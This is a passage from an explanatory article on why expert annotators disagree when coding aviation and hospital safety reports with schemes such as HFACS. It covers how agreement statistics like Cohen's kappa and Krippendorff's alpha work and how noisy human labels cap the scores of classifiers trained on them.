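# Disagreement among expert annotators of safety reports, and the limits of human labels as ground truth

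## Safety reports, coding schemes and gold labels

A safety report is a free-text account of an accident, a near miss or some other harm, written so that others can learn from it. Because thousands of such texts are hard to search or count, organisations employ experts to assign them codes from a coding scheme, a fixed list of categories such as "fatigue" or "equipment failure". Researchers call these experts annotators. Two competent annotators often give the same report different codes. This has long worried people who compile accident statistics. It also matters for machine learning, because developers train classifiers (programs that assign codes automatically) on the experts' codes, then score the classifiers by how well they reproduce those codes. The code that a developer treats as correct is the gold label.

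### Who writes the reports and who codes them

In aviation, the largest collection of voluntary reports from front-line staff belongs to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has run it since 1976 with funding from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators all submit reports. They have an incentive to do so because, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for many unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. Intake has grown from about 400 reports a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023.

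Most of these reports never receive detailed codes. Two analysts, from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen each report within five working days, put it in a broad category and decide whether it deserves full analysis. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than a fifth of reports reach the database. For each of these, an analyst fills in the ASRS coding form and may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. Staff then remove everything that could identify the reporter, check the coding and destroy the original, after which nobody can ask the reporter any more questions.

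The codes are mainly for retrieval and analysis. An investigator can use them to find every report of a near collision on a runway without reading the whole collection, and ASRS staff run such searches for the FAA, accident investigators, airlines and journalists. Using the codes for counts is riskier. The FAA advises against using ASRS data in general to work out distributions or trends, because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not verify the reports. Other organisations run their own voluntary programmes, which also depend on expert readers. Because the cost of expert reading limits what an organisation can learn from its reports, Hinson, Bynum and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on more than 50,000 rows of hand-labelled aviation data in *A Natural Language Processing Model for Analyzing Aviation Safety Event Reports*.

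Hospitals have similar systems. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* (de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) studied a 700-bed Dutch hospital where any member of staff could report an incident on paper, giving its nature, severity and place. The researchers themselves coded these reports, patients' complaints and reviews of inpatient deaths with the same scheme, so that the three sources could be compared. Staff reports rarely mentioned missed or delayed diagnoses, which appeared much more often in the other two sources.

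Their scheme was "incident type", a list of 13 categories, such as medication, documentation and patient accidents, from the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety. WHO's *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009) describes the framework as an information model that sets out the concepts patient safety staff need to describe an incident, and warns that it is not a classification, despite the name.

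### The four levels of HFACS

Many safety researchers classify the human causes of accidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed its first version from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. They took its four levels from the psychologist James Reason, whose "Swiss cheese" model traces an accident back from the last human act to weaknesses in supervision and management. *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann, Faaborg and colleagues, 2005) uses a version with 19 categories.

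| Level | What belongs there | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | What the crew did or failed to do | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The state of the crew and their surroundings | Adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical/mental limitations; crew resource management; personal readiness; physical environment; technological environment |
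| Unsafe supervision | What supervisors did or neglected | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a problem; supervisory violations |
| Organizational influences | Decisions and habits higher up | Resource management; organizational climate; organizational process |

A skill-based error is a failure in something a pilot does almost without thinking, such as a forgotten step or a lapse in scanning the instruments. In a decision error, the pilot carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is bad. Crew resource management covers how crew members communicate and coordinate with each other and with people outside the cockpit.

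The purpose of coding safety reports is to direct prevention. Wiegmann and colleagues had pilots code 14,436 accidents involving US general aviation (roughly, private and other non-airline flying) and found at least one skill-based error in 79.2% of them, which is an argument for spending on basic flying skills. That argument depends on the quality of the codes. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, points out that if the code depends on who reads the report, the counts become meaningless and prevention plans based on them may fail. Ergai's tests found some HFACS categories reliable and others not.

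### One report, three codes

The following report is invented. Speedbrakes, in the account, are panels on the wings that help to slow the aircraft after touchdown.

> This was the last of four flights, eleven hours after we came on duty. On the descent the controller offered us the left runway in place of the right, and I accepted. I called for the landing checklist while the first officer was still setting up the new approach, and we never armed the speedbrakes, which is an item on that checklist. They did not come up on touchdown. I pulled them by hand and we stopped with room to spare. There was no damage. We were both tired.

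Analyst A codes a skill-based error because the crew missed a checklist item, which *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS; Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) gives as an example of that category. Analyst B focuses on "I accepted" and sees a captain who agreed to a new runway without consulting the first officer, who then had to catch up. B codes a communication failure, which belongs under crew resource management in HFACS. Analyst C sees two people at the end of a long day, one of whom volunteers that they were tired, and codes fatigue as an adverse mental state.

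All three codes are defensible. HFACS allows an annotator to record all of them, since an accident can have several causes, and a fourth analyst might add a decision error for taking the runway at all. Disagreement arises when analysts differ over which causes deserve a code, or when a dataset has room for only one. It also depends on how fine the categories are. The analysts' form in NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System Database Fields* has a field called Primary Problem with 17 options, including weather, aircraft, procedure and human factors. A, B and C would probably all choose human factors, so this field would not show their disagreement. The form's more detailed list of human factors would show it, because Communication Breakdown and Fatigue are separate entries there.

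Disagreements like this one have different origins, and it is worth separating four of them because they call for different remedies.

The simplest is a slip by the annotator. Suppose an analyst records Distraction for the runway report. The analyst may have ticked the wrong line, since Distraction sits directly above Fatigue on NASA's form, or skimmed past the report's last sentence. A second reading would correct the code, and the analyst would agree that the earlier one was a mistake.

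Rereading a report does not help when the information is missing. B's code depends on a conversation that the captain neither describes nor rules out. A researcher who downloads the record years later cannot phone the captain to ask, as an ASRS analyst could. Wiegmann and colleagues had this problem with violations. HFACS separates routine violations, which are habitual and tolerated by those in charge, from exceptional ones, which are neither. An account of a single flight seldom reveals a pilot's habits. The researchers found the distinction too difficult to draw from the narratives and accident data, so they told their coders to record only "violation".

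Categories can also overlap. "We were both tired" could fit several of Shappell and Wiegmann's categories. They define mental fatigue as an adverse mental state and physical fatigue as an adverse physiological state. If the crew had broken the rules on rest, their tiredness would point to personal readiness, and if a supervisor's schedule had cut into their rest, it would point to planned inappropriate operations. Some of this ambiguity again comes from missing information, but a pilot after eleven hours on duty is usually tired in both mind and body, so calling the pilot would not settle which kind of fatigue to code.

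A real ASRS report shows the same thing in another scheme. *Cause Identification from Aviation Safety Incident Reports* (Abedin, Ng and Khan, 2014) uses 14 causes that NASA researchers had drawn up earlier. In its example, a crew strayed from its assigned altitude in bad weather with faulty instruments, after a 13-hour day. The first officer had slept four hours. Abedin and colleagues assigned Duty Cycle, which covers long days and inadequate rest. They did not assign Physical Factors, although its definition includes "being tired, fatigued" and the reporter writes that the crew were tired. The scheme's wording would support an annotator who added it. A clearer rule about which category takes precedence would settle such cases, though only by convention.

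Even if the captain had answered every question and the definitions were perfectly clear, A and C would still judge the causes differently. C thinks a rested crew would have armed the speedbrakes. A has seen well-rested crews miss items after a late runway change and thinks the tiredness was incidental. Nobody can fly the approach again to find out, and even if both causes played a part, there is no agreed measure of how large a part a cause must play to be coded. Shappell and Wiegmann themselves write that identifying a "primary" cause is "fraught with problems".

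Coding rules can hide this difficulty without removing it. In the 2005 study, coders could classify only the causes that federal accident investigators had already named. This kept the coders from speculating, but it left the causal judgement to the investigators. The study also defined the "seminal" error of an accident as the first human error in the sequence. In the runway report, that would be the captain's acceptance of the new runway, but only if accepting it was an error, and the analysts disagree about that kind of question.

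### Facts and causal attributions

ASRS analysts use one form to record very different kinds of information, such as "Aircraft Damaged" and "Fatigue". Whether the aircraft was damaged is a factual question. A reporter can get the answer wrong, and an analyst can miscode it, but an inspection of the aircraft would show who was right. Reporters do get facts wrong. The FAA notes, for example, that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

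Fatigue is more awkward because the word can stand for two claims. The first is that the crew were tired, which is close to factual, and duty records and sleep logs can provide evidence about it. The second is that tiredness contributed to the missed item, which is a causal claim about what would have happened otherwise. Annotators can agree on the first claim and disagree about the second, and a bare code in a database does not show which one the annotator meant.

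### How a gold label is made

Letting one annotator decide takes the least work. De Feijter and colleagues came close to this. Two of them discussed a sample of 300 reports until they agreed, then one coded the rest alone and the other coded a random tenth as a check. When only one person has read a report, nobody can tell whether a second would have disagreed. If C alone codes the runway report, it becomes a fatigue report, and the entry looks as certain as one on which a hundred analysts would agree.

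With several annotators, a project can take a majority vote, which filters out isolated slips fairly well. But the vote discards the minority's codes and usually the margin, so a three-to-two result looks the same in the data as five-to-zero. Voting can also produce odd results when annotators may choose several codes and the project counts each code separately. If three annotators each name a different human cause, each cause gets one vote out of three and none passes, so the record contains no human cause even though every annotator found one.

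Adjudication means settling the disagreement, either through discussion or by referring it to another expert. Wiegmann and colleagues used both. They recruited seven flight instructors, each with at least 1,000 hours in general aviation aircraft, and trained them in HFACS for about 16 hours. At least two instructors coded each accident independently. When their codes differed, the researchers called them into the laboratory to reconcile them, and the agreed code went into the database. Three human factors specialists then checked the classifications for misunderstandings of the scheme and changed less than 4% of them.

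Discussion is a good way to catch slips and misread definitions. Its value is less clear when two annotators have understood everything and still disagree about the cause. One of them gives way, perhaps because the other has a better argument or is more confident. The consensus code does not record the original codes or the reasons for the change, and researchers disagree about whether projects should keep them.

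All three procedures produce a structured label, a code in a field beside the free text. Machine-learning researchers call a label noisy if it may differ from the correct one, and the codes in safety databases are noisy structured labels in this sense. The term fits slips, and it fits missing information when the missing fact would have settled the code. It fits "Aircraft Damaged", but it is doubtful that the fatigue code on the runway report has a correct value. The two codes look alike in a downloaded file, so a developer who has not studied the coding scheme can easily treat both as imperfect records of a correct label.

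## How agreement is measured and how it limits a classifier's score

Researchers measure inter-annotator agreement by having two or more annotators code the same reports separately and then comparing their codes. This shows how much the codes depend on who assigned them. For intra-annotator agreement, one annotator codes the same reports twice, some weeks apart. Researchers use several formulas to calculate agreement, and these can give very different numbers for the same codes, so a reader needs to know what each one counts. Disagreement is also evidence of errors in the gold labels, and those errors limit the score that even a perfect classifier can get.

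### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of reports to which two annotators gave the same code:

pₒ = reports coded alike ÷ reports that both annotators coded

Analysts' codes have to be compared report by report. Two analysts could each code fatigue in 40 of 200 reports without having any of those reports in common, and their yearly totals would still match. Ross and Plunkett (2004) describe a similar result in *Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management*, where two patterns of root-cause codes correlated at 0.837 but raw agreement on individual cases was only 0.42.

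Percent agreement is easy to understand, but a score of zero does not represent the agreement expected by chance. In an invented example, two analysts read the same 100 reports and decide whether fatigue contributed to each event.

| | B codes fatigue | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A codes fatigue** | 10 | 10 |
| **A does not** | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 85 reports, so pₒ is 0.85. But A codes fatigue in 20% of reports and B in 15%. If they had handed out those codes without reading anything, both would have coded fatigue in about 3% of reports (0.20 × 0.15) and both would have left it out in 68% (0.80 × 0.85). That already makes 71% agreement. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 to measure agreement from this baseline:

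κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two annotators' rates of use for each category and adding up the products. The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the two analysts, Cohen's kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

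A baseline helps with long coding schemes such as HFACS, which has 19 categories. In the runway report, analyst A coded only a skill-based error and analyst B coded only a communication failure (crew resource management). If a researcher treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, A and B disagree on two categories and agree on the other 17, so their percent agreement is 89% even though they have no code in common.

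### More annotators and sets of codes

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa handles more by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. If two of three analysts give the runway report the same code and the third gives a different one, one of the three possible pairs agrees. If all three codes differ, none does. The share of agreeing pairs, averaged over all reports, replaces pₒ. To calculate the baseline, the researcher pools all the annotators' codes, squares each category's share of the pool and adds the squares. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Every report needs the same number of codes, but different people can code different reports.

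Krippendorff's alpha has looser requirements. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, built it on disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between codes that different annotators gave to the same report. Dₑ is the average distance between two codes drawn at random from the whole pool. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the codes match and 1 if they do not, and alpha is very close to Fleiss' kappa unless the sample is small. Alpha needs only pairs of codes to compare, so it still works when some annotators skipped some reports. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes alpha as the standard measure for data that trained observers produce from texts, pictures or recordings.

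The choice of coefficient depends partly on the comparison. Ergai, who had 125 people code 95 causal factors from accident reports with HFACS, used Cohen's kappa to compare each person's first and second attempts and Fleiss' kappa to compare people with each other. Percent agreement and alpha served for both. (Some aviation studies use yet another coefficient, r_wg, which compares the spread of the codes with the spread that random choice would produce.)

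Another advantage of alpha for safety reports is that the researcher can choose how to measure the distance between annotations. Annotators often record several causes for one event, so each annotation is a set of codes. If one analyst records a skill-based error and another records both that and a communication failure, exact matching counts this as complete disagreement. The MASI distance ("measuring agreement on set-valued items") gives partial credit. To calculate it, the number of codes in both sets is divided by the number in either, the result is multiplied by a weight, and the product is subtracted from 1. The weight depends on how the sets overlap: 1 if they are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code that the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing.

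In the case just described, the overlap is 1/2 and the weight is 2/3, so the product is 1/3 and the distance is 2/3. Suppose this happens on one report in four and the analysts match exactly on the rest.

| Report | Analyst A | Analyst B | Exact-match distance | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skill-based error | Skill-based error, crew resource management | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | Skill-based error | Skill-based error | 0 | 0 |
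| 3 | Adverse mental state | Adverse mental state | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Crew resource management | Crew resource management | 0 | 0 |

With exact matching, Dₒ is 0.25, Dₑ is 0.82 and alpha is 0.70. With MASI, Dₒ falls to 0.17. Dₑ also falls, to 0.76, because random pairs of sets sometimes overlap and get partial credit. Alpha rises to 0.78 even though the analysts' labels are the same, so an alpha computed with MASI should not be compared with one computed with exact matching.

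MASI gives no credit for choosing a neighbouring category. If one analyst records a decision error and another records a skill-based error, the distance between their labels is 1, the same as if the second had recorded a problem with organisational climate. HFACS puts decision errors and skill-based errors on the same level, so a researcher who wants to count such a pair as partial agreement needs a different distance measure.

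### Thresholds

Most authors who report a kappa or an alpha also describe it with an adjective, usually from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Krippendorff's rule is stricter. Researchers can rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, should draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and should discard anything lower. The fatigue codes in the first example have a kappa and an alpha of 0.48, which is moderate agreement on the other scale but too low to use under Krippendorff's rule.

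Both sets of cut-offs are conventions. Landis and Koch had no evidence that data become "substantially" better at 0.61. Krippendorff sensibly ties the minimum to how much harm a mistaken conclusion would do, so 0.8 cannot be right for every purpose. More disagreement is acceptable in codes that help an investigator find similar reports than in codes used to decide where an airline spends its training budget. A universal threshold is also suspect because kappa depends heavily on how common the category is.

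### When almost nothing is harmful

A recent medical study shows how much percent agreement and kappa can differ. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), general practitioners (GPs) read the medical records of 7,147 prisoners to look for harm that better care could have avoided. These were case notes rather than safety reports, but the task was similar because the GPs had to decide what went wrong from what colleagues wrote. Two GPs independently reviewed at least a tenth of the records in each prison. In a comparison of 3,447 cases, they agreed 92.9% of the time on whether avoidable harm was present, but kappa was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.17), which is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale.

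Rearranging Cohen's formula gives the chance agreement:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) ÷ (1 − κ) = (0.929 − 0.12) ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.92

If two reviewers had flagged harm as often as these GPs did but picked the records at random, they would have agreed about 92% of the time. The GPs, who read the notes, agreed about one percentage point more often than that.

We can roughly reconstruct the table behind these figures if we assume that both reviewers flagged harm at the same rate, q. Chance agreement is then q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.92 when q is about 4.2%. The reviewers disagreed on 7.1% of the cases, or about 244. Under this assumption, each reviewer was the only one to flag harm in about half of those.

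| | Second reviewer: harm | Second reviewer: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: harm** | 23 | 122 |
| **First reviewer: no harm** | 122 | 3,180 |

When one reviewer flagged harm, the other did so in only 23 of 145 cases, or 16%, whereas the other agreed 96% of the time when one saw no harm. The 92.9% agreement therefore consists almost entirely of cases in which neither GP found harm. The figure of 23 assumes that both reviewers flagged harm at equal rates, but it falls only to about 18 if one reviewer made all the unmatched flags. McFadzean and colleagues count even fewer harm cases that both reviewers submitted, 14, perhaps because the study team rejected some of the GPs' submissions as poor care that had harmed nobody.

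The same study also compared the GPs' judgements with the study team's on 335 cases. Agreement was only 69.0%, but kappa was 0.37. The GPs therefore matched each other much better than they matched the team by percent agreement, but less well by kappa. The same rearrangement gives a chance agreement of about 0.51 for these cases, as one would expect if harm and no harm were about equally common among them. The 69.0% agreement is some way above that level, whereas the GPs' 92.9% agreement with each other was barely above the level expected by chance for their cases.

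The same problem occurs outside prisons. Most categories in a coding scheme apply to few reports, and in one aviation reference set the annotators were unanimous 94% of the time but kappa was near zero. For a rare category, it is better to report agreement on positive and negative cases separately. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine coefficients and gives the formula for positive agreement, which is twice the number of cases that both annotators flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both. In the reconstructed table, this is 46 ÷ 290, again 16%.

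### Whether trained annotators guess

Some safety researchers reject chance correction. *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability* (Ross, Wallace and Davies, 2004) lists correction coefficients among the problem areas in measuring how consistently people apply a coding scheme. The objection is that trained analysts do not guess. An analyst who assigns the code "fatigue" has read the report, knows the definition and has a reason for the choice. If a second analyst makes the same choice, the scheme has worked as intended, and it makes no sense to attribute part of their agreement to chance.

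Researchers who take this view often prefer an index of concordance, A ÷ (A + D), where A is the number of times both analysts applied a code and D is the number of times only one did. The index excludes reports to which neither analyst applied the code, so it avoids the worst of the rare-category problem without any correction for chance. It is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.40, for the fatigue example and below 0.09 for the reconstructed prison table.

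The objection is surely right that experienced pilots do not code at random, but kappa does not assume that they do. The quantity pₑ is the agreement expected between two people who know how common each code is but know nothing about the individual report. A reader needs that reference point however the analysts chose their codes. Two coders who each gave the skill-based error code to a random 79.2% of accidents, the share that Wiegmann and colleagues found, would agree on 67% of them and reach an index of concordance of 0.66 without opening a file. If two real coders got the same figures, the index would show no benefit from their training and careful reading.

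The objection is stronger against a common reading of kappa as the share of agreement that is not due to luck. When a category is rare, this reading gives annotators too little credit. A GP who correctly finds no harm in 96 out of 100 records has used judgment to do so, but Cohen's formula treats nearly all the resulting agreement as expected by chance.

Kilem Gwet designed the coefficient AC1 to model guessing directly. As Tian and colleagues explain, Gwet assumed that an annotator either is certain, and then always right, or is unsure and picks at random, so chance agreement arises only when at least one annotator is guessing. With two categories, Gwet estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average rate at which the annotators use the category, and substitutes this for pₑ in Cohen's formula. The estimate never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as the category gets rarer. AC1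 is 0.79 in the fatigue example, where kappa is 0.48, and 0.92 in the reconstructed prison table, where kappa is 0.12.

Both prison figures are calculated correctly. AC1 is high because the reviewers nearly always agreed that nothing harmful had happened, while kappa is low because they seldom agreed on which cases were harmful. Kappa is more useful to someone who wants a list of harmful cases to learn from. Gwet's assumption that a confident annotator is always right is also hard to accept for safety reports, because A and C can both be confident about the runway report and code it differently.

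Specialists still disagree about which agreement coefficient to use. *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, itself part of the dispute, recounts how Zhao, Liu and Deng reviewed 22 coefficients in 2013 and found that all of them made unrealistic assumptions about annotators, alpha most of all. Krippendorff replied that most of the paradoxes they found came from their misleading use of language, and he continued to defend alpha as the standard.

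Agreement on safety reports can be measured fairly simply with conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one judgement given the other. Wallace and Ross prefer them in *Beyond Human Error* (2006) and consider the common coefficients problematic. For the prison reviewers, these probabilities are the 16% and 96% above. They are easier to understand than a kappa of 0.12, but they still need the base rate beside them, because 16% would be no better than chance if reviewers flagged 16% of all records. These reviewers flagged 4.2%. Subtracting 4.2 from 15.9 (the unrounded 16%) and dividing by the 95.8 points available above the base rate gives 0.12, the original kappa. When two annotators use a category equally often, kappa is this conditional probability rescaled so that the base rate is 0 and certainty is 1. If a study gives the full table of counts, readers can calculate whichever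 measure they prefer.

### The label ceiling

Disagreement among annotators also affects how to read a classifier's score. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct for each report, such as whether the aircraft was damaged. Let a be the share of gold labels that are correct, and let c be the classifier's true accuracy. The developer cannot observe c, only m, the share of reports on which the classifier matches the gold label.

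A match can happen in two ways. Both may be right, or both may be wrong, since with only two answers two wrong ones must be the same. If the classifier's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, then

m = ca + (1 − c)(1 − a)

Suppose that 90% of the labels are correct. A perfect classifier (c = 1) scores 0.90, the label ceiling, because it is marked wrong whenever the label is wrong. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.855 + 0.005, or 0.86. In general, with labels of this quality, m = 0.1 + 0.8c, so raising true accuracy by one percentage point raises the score by only 0.8 points. Better classifiers still score higher, but the gaps between their scores are smaller, so the developer needs a larger test set to detect them.

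A classifier can agree with human labels more often than two annotators agree with each other, so inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling on its score. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 82% of reports (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). A perfect classifier would agree with either annotator on 90% of reports, because only the annotator makes mistakes. A classifier that scores 86% against such labels is therefore above human agreement and can still improve.

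With more than two categories, a classifier and an annotator can both be wrong and still choose different codes, so they match less often by making the same mistake. The ceiling on the classifier's score is still a, but agreement between annotators drops slightly, to just over 81% if their errors are spread evenly over the other 18 HFACS categories.

### A lower ceiling for rare categories

Accuracy is a poor score for a rare category, for the same reason that percent agreement is. A classifier that never flags anything is 95% accurate on a category that applies to 5% of reports. Developers therefore often use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's flags that match a flag in the gold labels) and recall (the share of flags in the gold labels that the classifier finds). When precision and recall differ widely, F1 is close to the lower of the two.

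If 50 of 1,000 reports truly belong to the category, an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 19 of the other 950. The gold labels then contain 59 flags. A perfect classifier flags the right 50 reports and agrees with the gold labels on 97.1% of all reports. But only 40 of its flags match the gold labels, so its precision is 0.80 (40 of 50), its recall is 0.68 (40 of 59), and its F1 is 0.73. A developer who saw that F1 would probably conclude that the classifier needed more work.

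The following table uses the same sensitivity and specificity for categories of different frequency. The first two result columns compare two annotators who both have that sensitivity and specificity, and the last two score a perfect classifier against one of them. All errors are independent.

| Share of reports in the category | Annotators' percent agreement | Annotators' kappa | Perfect classifier's accuracy | Perfect classifier's F1 |
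|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.0% | 0.63 | 89.0% | 0.88 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 0.52 | 97.1% | 0.73 |
| 1% | 95.8% | 0.22 | 97.8% | 0.42 |

The annotators are equally skilled in every row, yet their kappa falls from "substantial" to "fair". That makes it risky to compare kappas from studies with different mixes of reports, or to conclude from a low kappa alone that the annotators were careless. Kappa and the F1 ceiling both fall because, when a category is rare, even a 2% false-alarm rate produces more wrong flags than there are true cases. At a frequency of 1%, about 20 of the 28 flags in every 1,000 gold labels are mistakes.

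F1 and positive agreement are the same calculation. If a developer treated one of the prison GPs as a classifier and scored that GP against the other, the F1 would be about 0.16. A classifier with an F1 of 0.5 on that task would match a GP's flags far more often than the second GP did, even though its score might look weak.

### When classifiers copy the annotators' mistakes

These ceilings depend on raters making errors independently, and often they don't. Tian and colleagues point out that raters read the same cases under the same guidelines, often after similar training, and that some cases mislead everyone. Earlier simulation studies treated raters as independent, but Tian and colleagues built a simulation in which two raters can be unsure or wrong about the same cases.

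A classifier learns from its annotators' codes, so it can learn their mistakes too. If analysts tick "Aircraft Damaged" whenever a report mentions a bird strike, even one that left no mark, a classifier trained on their codes will learn to associate bird strikes with damage. If the same analysts labelled the test reports, the classifier will repeat their mistake and be scored as correct.

Let w be the share of reports on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. For two categories, the score is

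m = a + c − 1 + 2w

This reduces to the earlier formula when errors are independent, because w then equals (1 − c)(1 − a). Suppose that 100 labels out of 1,000 are wrong and that a classifier makes 80 errors, each matching one of those wrong labels. It differs from the labels only on the other 20 mislabeled reports, so it scores 0.98, although its true accuracy is 0.92. A perfect classifier would still score 0.90, so a developer who picked the higher score would choose the worse classifier.

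A score above the estimated ceiling means either that the estimate was too low or that the classifier shares some of the annotators' errors. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test reports can't show which explanation is right, because the annotators' habits affect the labels in both parts. The developer needs test labels from people who did not label the training data, preferably with better evidence, such as a maintenance record that shows whether a bird strike left a dent.

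### Why agreement does not reveal accuracy

The formula for the ceiling requires the annotators' accuracy, a, but most projects have only a figure for agreement. If two annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of the reports. Agreement of 82% then implies an accuracy of either 90% or 10%, because two people who have a definition backwards agree as often as two who understand it. A developer can usually rule out the lower figure, but shared errors are harder to rule out. Two annotators who are each right on only 70% of reports can also agree on 82% if both are wrong on the same 21% of reports.

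Disagreement between two annotators sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. When they give different answers to a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 18% of reports, their average error rate is at least 9%, and their average accuracy is at most 91%. The prison reviewers disagreed on 7.1% of cases, so their average error rate was at least 3.5%, which is nearly as high as the 4.2% rate at which they flagged harm, according to the earlier reconstruction. High agreement does not set a minimum accuracy, because both annotators can make the same mistakes.

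A minimum has to come from outside the annotators' judgements, for example from an inspection of the aircraft or from duty records. Such evidence often does not exist. Ross and Plunkett observe that people tend to think of reliability in numerical data as a comparison with a gold standard, whereas every interpretation of a text is fallible. Reliability in coding texts is therefore the degree to which two or more fallible sources agree. Agreement is a reasonable aim for a coding scheme, but a developer who uses the resulting codes as gold labels is treating them as the missing standard.

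Causal codes pose a deeper difficulty, since a single correct code may not exist. Suppose that 70% of qualified analysts would code the runway report, and others like it, as a skill-based error and 30% as fatigue, and that each gold label comes from one analyst picked at random. A classifier that must give one code does best by always choosing skill-based error, which matches the label on 70% of these reports. Two analysts picked at random would agree on 58%. The classifier's score has a ceiling here too, but the 30% of labels it fails to match need not include any mistakes, and better-trained annotators might not raise the ceiling. Cases like this one motivate tests that replace the single gold label.

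## Coding experiments with safety professionals

The 70/30 split over the runway report is invented, but several researchers have measured real splits by giving the same accidents to many trained people. Most used HFACS or a scheme derived from it. The results differ, but the tasks were also very different. Naval aviators had to decide what had caused an accident, and those who coded the same accident had fewer than half of their codes in common. In the largest study, safety professionals sorted causes that a researcher had already picked out, and they chose the same category 69% of the time.

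### Naval aviators and 147 codes

In 2005 the US armed services agreed to use a common version of HFACS, called DOD-HFACS after the Department of Defense. It divides the categories into 147 finer codes, known as nanocodes. Under skill-based errors, for example, an investigator can choose from six nanocodes, including checklist error, procedural error and breakdown in visual scan.

O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested the scheme on 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators. They were training as aviation safety officers, who help to investigate accidents, and had been naval aviators for 7.4 years on average. Each read a summary of a real Navy accident and picked the nanocodes that applied. Of the 123, 58 coded an aeroplane accident and the other 65 coded a helicopter accident. The exercise counted towards their course grade, so they had a reason to take care,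 but they had practised using the scheme for only two hours.

O'Connor measured agreement on each nanocode with the within-group coefficient r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − s² ÷ σ²

Here s² is the variance of the aviators' answers, counting 1 if an aviator chose the code and 0 if not, and σ² is the variance that random answers would have. With A equally likely answers, σ² is (A² − 1) ÷ 12, or 0.25 for a yes-or-no question. On the aeroplane accident, 41 of the 58 aviators (70.7%) chose "checklist error", so s² is (41 × 17) ÷ (58 × 57), or 0.211, and r_wg is 1 − 0.211 ÷ 0.25, or 0.16.

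The score is low because only 57.8% of all possible pairs of aviators gave the same answer about the checklist error, even though seven in ten aviators chose the code. For yes-or-no questions, r_wg is Cohen's formula with chance agreement fixed at 50%, and (0.578 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 is again 0.16. Because chance agreement stays at 50% however rare a code is, codes that plainly do not apply score very high. The 11 nanocodes for the physical environment, for example, averaged 0.99 on both accidents.

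O'Connor took 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. A nanocode reaches it only if about 89% of the aviators choose it or about 89% leave it out. Seven codes for the aeroplane accident and ten for the helicopter accident were chosen by at least half of the aviators, but none of these reached 0.6. The closest was inadequate oversight by the command, which 87.7% chose for the helicopter accident (0.56). Among the codes that most aviators left out, 100 of 140 reached 0.6 for the aeroplane accident and 108 of 137 for the helicopter accident.

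A cut-off under which a code chosen by 87.7% of people fails understates how much the aviators agreed. O'Connor's averages for each category are enough to estimate how much two aviators' lists overlapped.

| | Aeroplane accident | Helicopter accident |
|---|---|---|
| Codes chosen by an average aviator | about 16 | about 17 |
| Codes that two aviators had in common | 5 or 6 | 8 |
| Chance that a second aviator chose a code that the first had chosen | 35% | 46% |
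| Chance that an aviator chose a code picked at random from the 147 | 11% | 12% |

Subtracting the base rate from these figures and rescaling, as for the prison reviewers, gives a kappa of roughly 0.27 for the aeroplane accident and 0.39 for the helicopter accident. The aviators were clearly responding to what they had read, but more than half of the causes one future safety officer recorded would be missing from a colleague's list.

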